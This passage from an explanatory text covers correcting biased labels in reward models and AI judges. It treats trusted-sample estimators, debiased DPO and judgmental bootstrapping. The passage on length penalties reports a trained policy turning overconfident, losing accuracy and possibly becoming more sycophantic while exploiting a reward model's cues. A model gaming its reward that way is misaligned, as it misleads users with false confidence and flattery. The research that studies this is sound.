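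The researchers traced much of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which judges had chosen a full answer over a refusal less than half as long. The method had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, although the judges were probably right to choose the longer answer. Restoring the weights to 1 removed about two thirds of the damage without reducing the gain on hard comparisons. Setting separate targets for chat, code, maths and two kinds of safety question avoided nearly all of the damage, but lowered performance on RewardBench 2 more.

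Unlike the smooth curve through reward and length, this method uses known correct answers, so it has some basis for judging whether a longer answer deserves its higher reward. The weights were only weakly related to length, and a simpler reweighting by length alone did far worse. But the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure the results, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent test. The calculation took about 2,000 hours on advanced AI chips. It need not be repeated for every model, because the weights worked about as well for smaller and larger models of the same family, but they worked much less well for a model from another family.

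### When removing one bias strengthens another

Cues tend to occur together, and correcting for one can leave or create errors in another. Suppose a reward model gives long answers an undeserved 0.4 points and answers with a bulleted list an undeserved 0.3, and that 80% of long answers contain a list, compared with 20% of short ones. An analyst who knows only about length will find that long answers score 0.58 higher on average than equally good short ones (0.4 + 0.3 × (80% − 20%)), and will subtract 0.58 from each long answer.

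| Answer | Undeserved reward before | Undeserved reward after |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with a list | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Long, without a list | 0.40 | −0.18 |
| Short, with a list | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Short, without a list | 0 | 0 |

After the correction, long and short answers have the same average reward, so a test would show no length bias. But a policy trained on the corrected reward would score highest by writing short answers with lists. Adding lists to the regression would fix this example, though only if the analyst thought to include them.

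Lamparth and colleagues observed a similar shift in training. They trained a small language model against a public reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice results would have concluded that the correction worked. Without the length penalty, training didn't change the model's stated confidence or its accuracy on the open-ended questions.

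A likely reason is that phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" make a response longer, and many reward models give lower scores to responses that contain them. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Once length was penalized, dropping such phrases reduced the penalty and also raised the reward model's score.

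Agreement and length can also be linked. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length could therefore encourage sycophancy, although the researchers found no significant change in sycophancy in their own training experiment.

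They also proved that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't rule out these problems, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof constructs several starting models with identical results on the fixed set. After training with the same corrected reward, one policy improves without these problems, one shifts to another bias, and one gets worse from overcorrection. The test can't distinguish these outcomes because the trained policies write answers that aren't in the fixed set.

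Researchers can test a correction by training one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then comparing their answers for quality and for features other than the one corrected. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting models. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without strengthening another. For twelve of them, the trained policy reportedly produced better results, so some of those may well have succeeded.

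Such a comparison covers only the cues that someone has thought to measure, and some cues are hard to guess. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give systematically higher or lower scores to text that resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. The researchers had to calculate each answer's probability under ten language models to find this pattern, which a developer would not notice by reading the answers.

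## Using a small trusted sample to correct many biased labels

Correcting for a specific cue works only if someone suspects that the cue biases raters and knows how much it should affect their judgments. A developer who can afford a few better judgments can instead measure the bias with a trusted sample, a small set of pairs labeled by both the usual raters and more reliable judges, such as experts. The developer then uses the difference between the two sets of labels to correct an estimate based on all the usual raters' labels.

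### Measuring the gap and subtracting it

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientists with many machine predictions and few real measurements. For a simple average it matches the "difference estimator", an older tool of survey statisticians:

corrected estimate = average of the cheap labels − average gap on the trusted sample

The gap for each case is the cheap label minus the trusted one. In an invented example, cheap raters compare a long answer with a short one in 10,000 pairs and prefer the long one in 62%. Experts and cheap raters both judge another 400 pairs from the same source, and the cheap raters prefer the long answer in 60% and the experts in 50%. Subtracting the average gap gives a corrected estimate of how often experts would prefer the long answer: 62 − (60 − 50) = 52%.

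This differs from the experts' own 50% because the raters chose the long answer slightly less often in the 400 pairs than in the 10,000. The long answers in the trusted sample were probably a little weaker than usual, and the formula adjusts for that.

To find the margin of error, count a label as 1 if it favours the long answer and 0 if it doesn't. With n trusted pairs and N others,

standard error = √(variance of the gaps / n + variance of the cheap labels / N)

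If raters and experts disagree on 14% of the 400 pairs, the variance of the gaps is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. The variance of the raters' labels is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The standard error is therefore √(0.13/400 + 0.24/10,000), or 1.9 percentage points.

| Estimate | Long answer preferred | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap labels only | 62% | 0.5 points |
| Experts only | 50% | 2.5 points |
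| Corrected | 52% | 1.9 points |
| Corrected, best weight | 51.4% | 1.7 points |

The cheap labels alone give the most precise estimate, but of the wrong quantity. Without them, the experts would have to judge about 720 pairs to match the corrected estimate's precision. The number of expert judgments saved depends on how often the two groups agree. If they disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs and the 10-point gap stayed the same, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the experts' labels alone.

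The last row of the table comes from a refinement that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced to deal with poor cheap labels:

corrected estimate = trusted average + λ × (cheap average on the other pairs − cheap average on the trusted pairs)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the trusted labels. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two averages of the cheap labels differ only by chance. The estimate is most precise when λ equals the covariance of the cheap and trusted labels divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the cheap labels. Here that is 0.18 / (1.04 × 0.24), or 0.72. Without the factor (1 + n/N), this formula gives the slope of Theil's regression line.

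The developer also has to estimate λ from the trusted sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that with few trusted labels, the error in λ can make the refined method worse than ignoring the cheap labels. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between cheap and trusted labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels. This threshold is 0.05 with 400 trusted labels and 0.24 with 20. The correlation in the example is 0.73, well above the threshold for 400, but the threshold starts to matter if the developer divides the 400 pairs among 20 subjects and corrects each subject separately.

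### From an average to a trained model

A reward model learns by reducing the average penalty on its labels, and the same subtraction works on that average:

corrected loss = average penalty on the cheap labels − average over trusted pairs of (penalty with the cheap label − penalty with the expert label)

Training follows the gradient of this loss, which shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change it. Write p for the model's probability that the first answer is better, and J for the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The label is 1 if the judge chose the first answer and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

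gradient for one pair = (p − label) × J

corrected gradient = average of (p − cheap label) × J − average over trusted pairs of (expert label − cheap label) × J

The second average is zero wherever expert and rater agree, so the whole correction comes from the 56 trusted pairs on which they disagree.

Suppose the reward model has only one parameter, a bonus for the longer answer, and every pair lists the longer answer first. The corrected gradient is (p − 0.62) − (0.50 − 0.60), or p − 0.52. Training stops when p reaches 0.52, which gives a bonus of 0.08 in log-odds. Training on the cheap labels alone would give a bonus of 0.49.

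The subtraction works without anyone identifying length as a source of bias. In a larger model, it applies to every feature the model can represent, including biases that nobody suspected. But a trusted sample gives imprecise estimates for rare features. If a feature distinguishes the two answers in only 2% of pairs, the sample contains about eight such pairs, and with the same variance as before, the 95% margin of error on their gap is about 25 points.

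With a large model, the corrected loss can also fall without limit. On a trusted pair where expert and rater disagree, the difference between the two penalties equals the lead the model gives to the expert's choice. An ordinary penalty levels off near zero as this lead grows, but the difference keeps growing with it. A network that can memorise the 56 pairs could therefore keep lowering the corrected loss by widening those leads, so developers need to stop training early or constrain the network in some other way.

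### Debiased preference optimisation

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the corrected loss to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model. DPO scores an answer by β × ln(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability), then fits those scores to the labels with the usual Bradley–Terry penalty.

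Their method, debiased DPO, also allows the trusted pairs to contain answers from a different model. It multiplies each trusted pair's correction by a density ratio:

weight = (probability of answer A from the model behind the cheap pairs / probability of A from the model behind the trusted pairs) × (the same ratio for answer B)

Suppose half the answers in the cheap data are long, compared with a quarter in the trusted data, and the two sets don't differ otherwise. Long answers are twice as common in the cheap data, so a trusted pair of long answers gets a weight of 2 × 2 = 4. A mixed pair gets 1.33, and a pair of short answers gets 0.44. With these weights, the correction reflects the mix of answers in the cheap data.

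These weights adjust for differences in the answers, but not in the prompts. They also can't make up for cases missing from the trusted sample. If no trusted answer contains a list, we can't use the weights to learn how raters misjudge lists. For real text, the ratio is a product of one factor per token, so a few pairs can end up with very large weights.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on small language models. One fifth of the pairs had trusted labels, and the rest had only poor ones.

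| Task | Win rate, uncorrected mix | Win rate, debiased DPO | Win rate, all labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In the first three rows, the researchers made the poor labels by reversing 40% of the good ones at random. This noise turns a 70% preference into a 54% one but never changes which answer wins on average. The last row is a more realistic test of bias, in which a small AI judge supplied the poor labels and a larger one stood in for people. The two judges agreed on 62% of pairs. In this test, the correction closed about 60% of the gap to fully trusted labels, compared with about 90% for summaries.

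The experiments omit an important baseline, training on the trusted fifth alone. With 38–40% disagreement between the trusted and biased labels, the correction could easily do worse than that baseline. At the start of DPO training, the predicted preference probability p is one half for every pair, so a trusted label contributes a variance of about 0.25 to the gradient, while the gap between trusted and biased labels contributes about 0.4. The experiments also don't test the density ratios in debiased DPO, because the researchers picked the trusted pairs at random from the same pool, so every true ratio is 1.

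A second method in the same paper estimates preference probabilities directly, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. For summaries, it raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, well below the 85.3% from fully trusted labels. An existing method without the correction did better, at 73.1%.

### Accepting some bias to reduce variance

Unbiased corrections have a limit that more cheap labels can't overcome. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derived it by comparing three gradients: one from the trusted labels, one from the cheap labels on the same n pairs, and one from the cheap labels on N other pairs. Their method mixes all three:

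estimate = a × (trusted) + b × (cheap, other pairs) + (1 − a − b) × (cheap, same pairs)

Let B be the size of the bias in the cheap gradient, σ² and σ_c² the variances of the trusted and cheap gradients for a single pair, and C their covariance. Then

mean squared error = (1 − a)²B² + [(1 − a − b)²σ_c² + a²σ² + 2a(1 − a − b)C] / n + b²σ_c² / N

The first term is the squared bias and the rest is variance. Earlier methods set a = 1, which removes the bias, but their variance cannot fall below S/n, where S = σ² − C²/σ_c². In the length example, S is 0.115, so even with unlimited cheap labels the standard error is 1.7 points. The cheap labels can therefore make the estimate from 400 expert judgments at most as precise as one from about 870 expert judgments alone.

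Frankel and colleagues get below this floor by letting a fall below 1, which gives the trusted labels less weight and keeps some of the bias. With unlimited cheap labels, the best choice is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

and the mean squared error becomes a × S/n. With a bias of 10 points, a is 0.97 and almost nothing changes. If the bias were only 1 point and the variances stayed the same, a would be 0.26, and the typical error would fall from 1.7 points to 0.9.

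B is unknown and hard to estimate. With 400 trusted pairs, the measured gap has a standard error of 1.8 points, too large to tell a 1-point bias from none. Mani and colleagues note that methods which mix biased and unbiased estimates tend to do badly when the bias is about as large as 1/√n, or 5 points here. ABC-Align estimates the quantities it needs during training and keeps adjusting a and b. It also measures the total bias over all parameters. A bias towards length could be a small part of that total, so the method might reduce the overall error while leaving much of the length bias in place.

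In the main reward-model experiment, Frankel and colleagues again reversed labels at random. When 20% of the labels were reversed and 1% of the pairs (about 780) had trusted labels, ABC-Align correctly predicted 77% of held-out preferences, compared with 70% for an unbiased method and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. They also tried labels from other reward models, whose errors depended on style, with trusted labels for 5% of the pairs.

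| Source of cheap labels | Its agreement with held-out labels | Trusted labels only | Uncorrected mix | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align does best in every row, but some of its gain may come from steadier training rather than from corrected bias. Adding labels from an untrained scorer raised accuracy by 5 points, even though that scorer agrees with the trusted labels half of the time and so should carry no useful information. In the first row, the model that produced the cheap labels already agreed with 82% of the held-out labels, while the model trained with its help agreed with 76%. A developer in that position could have used the labeling model instead.

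ABC-Align also performed best in DPO and in reinforcement learning on school maths problems with checkable answers. In DPO, it reached 72% accuracy with 5% trusted labels, compared with 68% from training on 30% trusted labels alone. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that the bias it accepts can persist through training and describe a variant that gradually removes it.

### Calibrating an AI judge's scores

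A trusted sample can also correct numerical scores directly. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared correcting scores with a straight line, fitted by a method similar to Theil's, and with a neural network that can learn a curve. GPT-4 supplied the reference scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge was an artificial one, a formula that lowered GPT-4's scores by about 0.7 on average, distorted the scale and gave some wordy answers a bonus.

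| Average absolute error | 100 trusted scores | 1,500 trusted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| Neural network | 0.340 | 0.320 |

The uncorrected error was 0.738, so 100 trusted scores gave most of the improvement. The line gained nothing from the other 1,400 because it can't represent a curve. Morandi recommends the line for 50 to 100 trusted scores, partly because it reproduced the spread of the reference scores better in that range, with a divergence of 0.031 against the network's 0.058. That advantage may have been luck, since the line averaged 0.060 over 50 repetitions with new random data and Morandi ran the network only once.

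Neither correction changes which of two answers wins, because each depends only on the score and rises with it. The line's slope is still useful as a warning. Morandi suggests that developers examine the judge instead of correcting its scores if the slope is probably below about 0.3. The paper also describes pooling information across scoring criteria, so that estimates for a criterion with five trusted scores can use data from the others. The same idea could help a company that has only a few expert checks on each rater, but Morandi tested only one criterion.

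### When the trusted labels are biased too

Most of this research corrects AI labels towards human ones, but the same mathematics can correct ordinary raters towards experts, or immediate ratings towards ratings made in hindsight. The result can only be as good as the trusted judgments, whose possible faults an earlier section described. When those judgments come from experts, the less trusted labels cancel out of the corrected average over repeated samples, leaving the experts' average, including any bias. If experts overrate long answers by 5 points, the corrected 52% should have been 47%, and the standard error does not include this bias.

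In several of these experiments, the trusted labels came from AI. Xia and colleagues used larger language models in place of people for some tasks, and Frankel and colleagues ran their DPO experiment on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose scores, as Morandi explains, are GPT-4 ratings. Such experiments can show that a method moves cheap labels closer to the trusted ones, but not that the trusted ones are better.

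*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows how much the choice of reference matters. Its method removes an AI judge's preference for length when picking the best answers to a prompt. This helped on a benchmark whose human labels didn't favor length. On Nectar, a dataset ranked by GPT-4, the share of the top two answers that the judge found fell from 58% to 52% after the correction, because GPT-4's ranking also rewarded detail. The correction also hurt on a set of summaries scored by people, who tended to give longer summaries higher scores. They may have been right to do so, since a longer summary can cover more, but the scores alone can't show whether they were.

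### Choosing the trusted pairs

All of these corrections assume that the average gap is the same on the trusted pairs as on the rest. Random selection ensures this at the time of sampling, though the gap may drift later. Developers have reason to choose close comparisons instead, because expert time is expensive and those comparisons seem to need experts most.

Suppose half of the 10,000 pairs are close and half are easy. Raters choose the long answer in 72% of close pairs and 52% of easy ones, while experts would choose it in 52% of both, so the average gap between raters and experts is 10 points. If the developer sends only close pairs to the experts, the measured gap is 20 points. Subtracting that from the raters' overall rate of 62% gives a corrected estimate of 42% instead of 52%. The correction replaces a bias towards long answers with an equally large bias towards short ones.

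Weights can correct the estimate if the developer knows how the pairs were selected and every kind of pair had some chance of inclusion. With 300 close pairs and 100 easy ones, the unweighted average gap is 15 points. Weighting each kind by its true share, one half, brings the average back to 10. Experts can then spend most of their time on close pairs without distorting the estimate.

Weights fail when the chance of getting a trusted judgment depends on what that judgment would be. Experts might skip pairs in which they find the long answer misleading but hard to refute, or customers whose problem came back might stop answering surveys. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection on housing data in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. It biased every method they tried, including the one that used only trusted cases.

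They also warn against using the same trusted cases both to train an AI judge and to correct it. If a developer trains the judge on the 400 expert-labelled pairs and then measures its gap on those pairs, the gap will look too small, because the judge was trained on the answers.

A simple check is to compare the cheap labels inside and outside the trusted sample. In the original example these were 60% and 62%, a difference well within chance for 400 pairs. In the example with only close pairs they would be 72% and 62%, which is a clear warning. Passing the check doesn't prove that the samples match, since they could still differ in something that affects the experts' labels but not the raters', such as how many answers contain a subtle factual error.

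## Replacing a judge with a linear model of that judge

Correcting labels with a trusted sample requires at least a few judgments that are better than the rest. Judgmental bootstrapping replaces a judge with a regression of that judge's past ratings on the cues, so it requires neither better judgments nor data on outcomes.

Suppose an engineer at the support company rates 200 answers, and an analyst records how many correct steps each one contains and how long it is. The regression might give

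rating = 2 + 1 × (correct steps) + 0.5 × (length in hundreds of words)

The equation always gives a 7 to an answer with four correct steps and 200 words, but the engineer might give the same answer an 8 one morning and a 6 on a tired afternoon. If the engineer's departures from the equation are mostly noise, the equation's scores should track answer quality better than the engineer's do. For preference labels, the analyst would instead fit a logistic regression that predicts the engineer's choices from the differences between the two answers' cues.

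### The lens model equation

Psychologists use the lens model equation to work out when such a copy will be more accurate than the original. The name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who compared cues to a lens through which a judge sees the criterion. The equation combines two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the judge's ratings and the other predicting the criterion:

validity of the judge = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

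Validity here means the correlation between the ratings and the criterion. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) applied the equation to 29 clinical psychologists, whose averages are in the last column.

| Term | Definition | Average |
|---|---|---|
| R_e | Correlation between the criterion and the best linear prediction of it from the cues | 0.46 |
| R_s | Correlation between the judge's ratings and the linear model of the judge | 0.77 |
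| G | Correlation between the predictions of the two linear models | 0.68 |
| C | Correlation between what the two models leave unexplained in the ratings and in the criterion | 0.08 |

The first part of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24. The second part, which covers any valid insight that a linear rule misses, is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or 0.05. The total is 0.29, close to the psychologists' actual average of 0.28. (Multiplying rounded averages doesn't reproduce it exactly.)

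The linear model of a judge is perfectly consistent, so its R_s is 1 and the second part of the equation vanishes. That leaves G × R_e, which is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Replacing the typical psychologist with the model gains 0.07 by removing inconsistency and loses 0.05 of insight, for a small net gain.

In general, the model is more accurate than the judge when

G × R_e × (1 − R_s) > C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

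With the psychologists' averages for the other terms, this holds as long as C is below about 0.13.

The argument for judgmental bootstrapping therefore has three premises. Judges weight the cues sensibly, so a model that copies their weights is worth having. They apply those weights inconsistently, so a model that applies them consistently can improve on their judgments. And they have little valid insight beyond a linear rule, so the model loses little accuracy by leaving that insight out.

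### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

The psychologists had to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that gives each patient a profile of 11 scores. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each judge rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Their accuracy was measured against the patients' diagnoses, roughly half of which were psychosis.

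Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians believed that the pattern across the scores mattered and that adding up individual scores would be a poor substitute. This should have put linear models at a disadvantage.

Goldberg fitted a separate regression to each psychologist's ratings. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model's ratings correlated better with the diagnoses than the psychologist's own did. No psychologist's correlation exceeded their model's by more than about 0.01. The highest correlation was 0.39 for a psychologist and 0.43 for a model, while a regression fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46.

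Goldberg had fitted those models to all the cases on which he tested them. He therefore also fitted them to part of the data and used the rest to compare each model with the psychologist it modeled.

| Profiles used to fit | Profiles used to compare | Average gain in validity | Models better than their judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 861 | The same 861 | 0.03 | 86% |
| 430 | 431 | 0.03 | 86% |
| 215 | 646 | 0.02 | 79% |
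| 123 | 738 | 0.02 | 79% |
| 86 | 775 | 0.02 | 72% |

The models' advantage persisted on new cases, although it shrank when they were fitted to fewer profiles. On the 200 patients from the setting where the psychologists did best, models fitted to 66 profiles beat 97% of the psychologists, and those fitted to 33 beat 62%.

The typical model was more accurate than the typical psychologist in five of the seven samples. In one of the other two, the psychologists were clearly more accurate, at 0.20 against 0.13. Their C there was 0.19, the highest of any sample, so they seem to have noticed something real that a linear rule missed.

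### The record on other tasks

*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reviewed eleven comparisons between experts and their models, including Goldberg's. The models were more accurate than the experts in eight, tied in two, and less accurate in one. The tasks included predicting students' grades, loan defaults and the success of insurance salesmen.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgment tasks (249 in the 2008 journal version). Validity averaged 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. This difference probably overstates the benefit, because many of the experiments did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases. When C is zero, the equation implies that the model has higher validity than any inconsistent judge whose validity is positive. They also point out that a real test of a model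 needs new cases.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded studies in which judges received feedback. Across 52 tasks, the average gain from using the model was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. They count 42 tasks in which the model did better than the judge, but their tables list gains for only 35, no difference for six, and losses for eleven. On a subset of 44 tasks, correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the estimated gain from 0.07 to 0.23. The corrected figure estimates the gain under perfect measurement, so the uncorrected one is a better guide to what a company would see in its own data.

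A gain of 0.07 is modest. If it raised the correlation between the support company's immediate and later ratings from 0.50 to 0.57, and both sets of ratings were normally distributed, the immediate ratings would order two randomly chosen answers correctly 69% of the time instead of 67%.

### Do the judge's weights matter?

In 1971 the psychologist Robyn Dawes explained the success of these models by saying they extract a judge's valid principles from erratic behaviour. He withdrew that explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), writing "I was wrong". An assistant had generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each of several prediction tasks. The sizes of the weights were random, but Dawes had chosen the direction of each cue in advance so that, for example, higher test scores always counted in a student's favour.

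Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a linear model "proper" if its weights come from fitting the criterion, and "improper" if they come from anywhere else, such as a judge, a random number generator or a decision to weight every cue equally. The table gives average validities for five tasks. The cues are standardized, so equal weights give them equal influence.

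| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
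| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights on the first two tasks and better on the next two. Equal weights did better than the judges' weights on all five. The judges' weights clearly beat random weights only on the last task, in which people estimated values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses using a formula. According to Armstrong, these people had practised for 11 days and were told the correct value after every trial.

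The sizes of the weights matter so little because different weightings of the same cues produce similar rankings. If X and Y are standardized, uncorrelated cues, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. If the cues themselves correlate at 0.5, the two scores correlate at 0.93. With little data, weights estimated from outcomes can even predict worse than equal weights. In the fourth task, weights fitted to half of the students had a validity of 0.38 on new cases, compared with 0.48 for equal weights. Dawes advises having as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue before preferring fitted weights to equal ones.

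Judges therefore need to know much less than the first premise suggests. They only have to identify relevant cues and know whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome. In a study Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did.

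The sign of each weight still matters, though, because X + Y and X − Y don't correlate when X and Y are unrelated and equally variable. Dawes could safely assume that good test scores don't make a student worse, but nobody can assume that extra length makes an answer better. If judges favour length where it does harm, a model of those judges gives length the wrong sign, and the robustness of linear models doesn't correct that error.

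### How much do judges lose to inconsistency?

In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, R_s averaged 0.80, so linear models explained about 64% of the variance in judges' ratings. The rest is partly noise and partly the effect of cues that the analyst left out or that the judge combined nonlinearly. R_s alone can't separate the two, but repeated ratings of the same cases can.

The second premise seems to hold better for novices than for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average gain of 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts included zero. In one study of weather forecasters, the models brought no gain on any of four temperature and rainfall tasks. Forecasters find out every day whether they were right, which gives them a chance to become both accurate and consistent. However, the evidence on expertise isn't settled, because correcting for measurement error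 put the gain for experts slightly above that for novices.

An experiment shows that removing inconsistency helps when judges know little about the subject. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) preregistered their analysis and recruited 1,440 people in the United States. Without receiving feedback, each person guessed the average high temperature for every month in three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Some randomly chosen participants could first pick a large American city and see its temperature curve.

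The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 guesses for each city and replaced the guesses with the curve's values. The only cue was the month.

| City | Error without a reference city | Error with a reference city |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.5°F | 9.7°F |
| Elsewhere in the northern hemisphere | 15.9°F | 12.5°F |
| Southern hemisphere | 17.9°F | 15.9°F |

Replacing the raw guesses with the curve's values lowered the average error by 0.75°F for people without a reference city and 0.63°F for people with one, about 5% in each group. It helped most for cities in the southern hemisphere and had no clear effect for American cities. Giving people a reference city cut the average error by far more, 3.4°F, because it supplied information they lacked.

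Averaging each person's guesses for the months before and after had a similar effect to fitting the curve, which suggests that the curve worked by smoothing out jitter. Smoothing doesn't correct a consistent mistake. If someone forgets that January is summer in Sydney, a smooth curve through their guesses will still have the seasons reversed.

### What a linear model leaves out

Whether the third premise holds, that judges have little valid insight beyond a linear rule, depends heavily on the task. C averages only 0.05 across Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks, but it is 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It is also higher when judges find the cues themselves (0.13) than when an experimenter gives them a list (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that these judges were using information that the researchers had left out of their models.

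When a judge outperforms their linear model, the reason is sometimes a fault in the model rather than the judge's insight. Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping, a study by Libby (1976) in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. But several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, better than both the officers and the models.

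In other cases the judge does have information that the model lacks. In Meehl's example, a formula for picking racehorses may work well until a horse breaks a leg, which anyone at the track can see but which isn't in the formula. An analyst can add a cue for the horse's health, but only after thinking of it. Armstrong notes that researchers had not found such cases to be a serious problem, though most of their studies gave judges little opportunity to use outside information.

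That limitation matters most in forecasting over time. *Judgement or models* (1996) points out that much of the support for models of judges comes from tasks with little contextual information, where researchers had specified the cues in advance and each value of a cue was unrelated to the last. A sales manager, by contrast, works with figures that depend on earlier figures and with news of a competitor's strike or a coming promotion. Armstrong also found little research on time series. In the one such study in his review, 13 managers forecast a magazine's yearly advertising pages, and models of those managers reduced the average error by 6.4%. But the researchers had shuffled and concealed the years, so the managers couldn't use what they knew about the period.

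Judging chatbot answers is more like the sales manager's task than the psychologists'. A judge reading an answer can notice that one command would delete the customer's files, which no list of countable features is likely to include. For example, suppose an analyst models the immediate ratings from the support company's users with length as the only cue. The model gives every long answer an 8 and every short one a 6. If long answers average 5.75 after a week and short ones 6.25, the model's ratings correlate −0.13 with the later ratings, while the users' own ratings correlate 0.5. Here C is about 0.65, because almost everything the users got right was in the part of their ratings that length doesn't explain. The model leaves that part out and keeps the users' bias toward long answers.

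### Averaging judges can make the model unnecessary

An analyst can also reduce noise by averaging several judges' ratings. Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, then fitted a linear model to the averages.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| R_s | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Validity of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Validity of the linear model | 0.31 | 0.33 |

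Averaging the psychologists' judgments raised validity from 0.28 to 0.35, more than modelling did. Modelling the average then lowered validity slightly, to 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the noise, so R_s was higher and the model had less inconsistency to eliminate. The average had also kept the nonlinear insight that the psychologists shared, which was lost in the linear model. With these figures, the model would be more valid than the average only if C were below about 0.09, and it was 0.13.

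Other studies give conflicting evidence on whether this is typical. Armstrong reports that in the study of Illinois students' grades, most models of individual judges were more accurate than the judges' combined forecast. A model of the Oregon admissions committee also beat the committee's average rating, but that study had a median of only five raters per applicant and outcomes for only 19 students. In the study of insurance salesmen, a model of the managers' consensus was no more accurate than the managers' combined forecast.

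Using the model takes much less of people's time than averaging, which requires several people to judge every new case. Goldberg suggests modelling the average when experts' time is scarce, since the model, at 0.33, was still more accurate than the typical psychologist and needed no further ratings. The same reasoning applies to preference data with one label per pair. If a developer assigns pairs to judges at random and fits one equation to all the labels, the equation estimates something close to the judges' average weights, even though no two judges saw the same pair. Reward models also learn from many judges' pooled labels, but they use far more flexible equations.

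Copying one excellent judge would be better still, but there may be no way to identify that judge without known outcomes. The psychologists' consistency was unrelated to their accuracy. Models of judges who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group, while models of those who disagreed with it did either much better or much worse.

### A bias that judges share goes into the model

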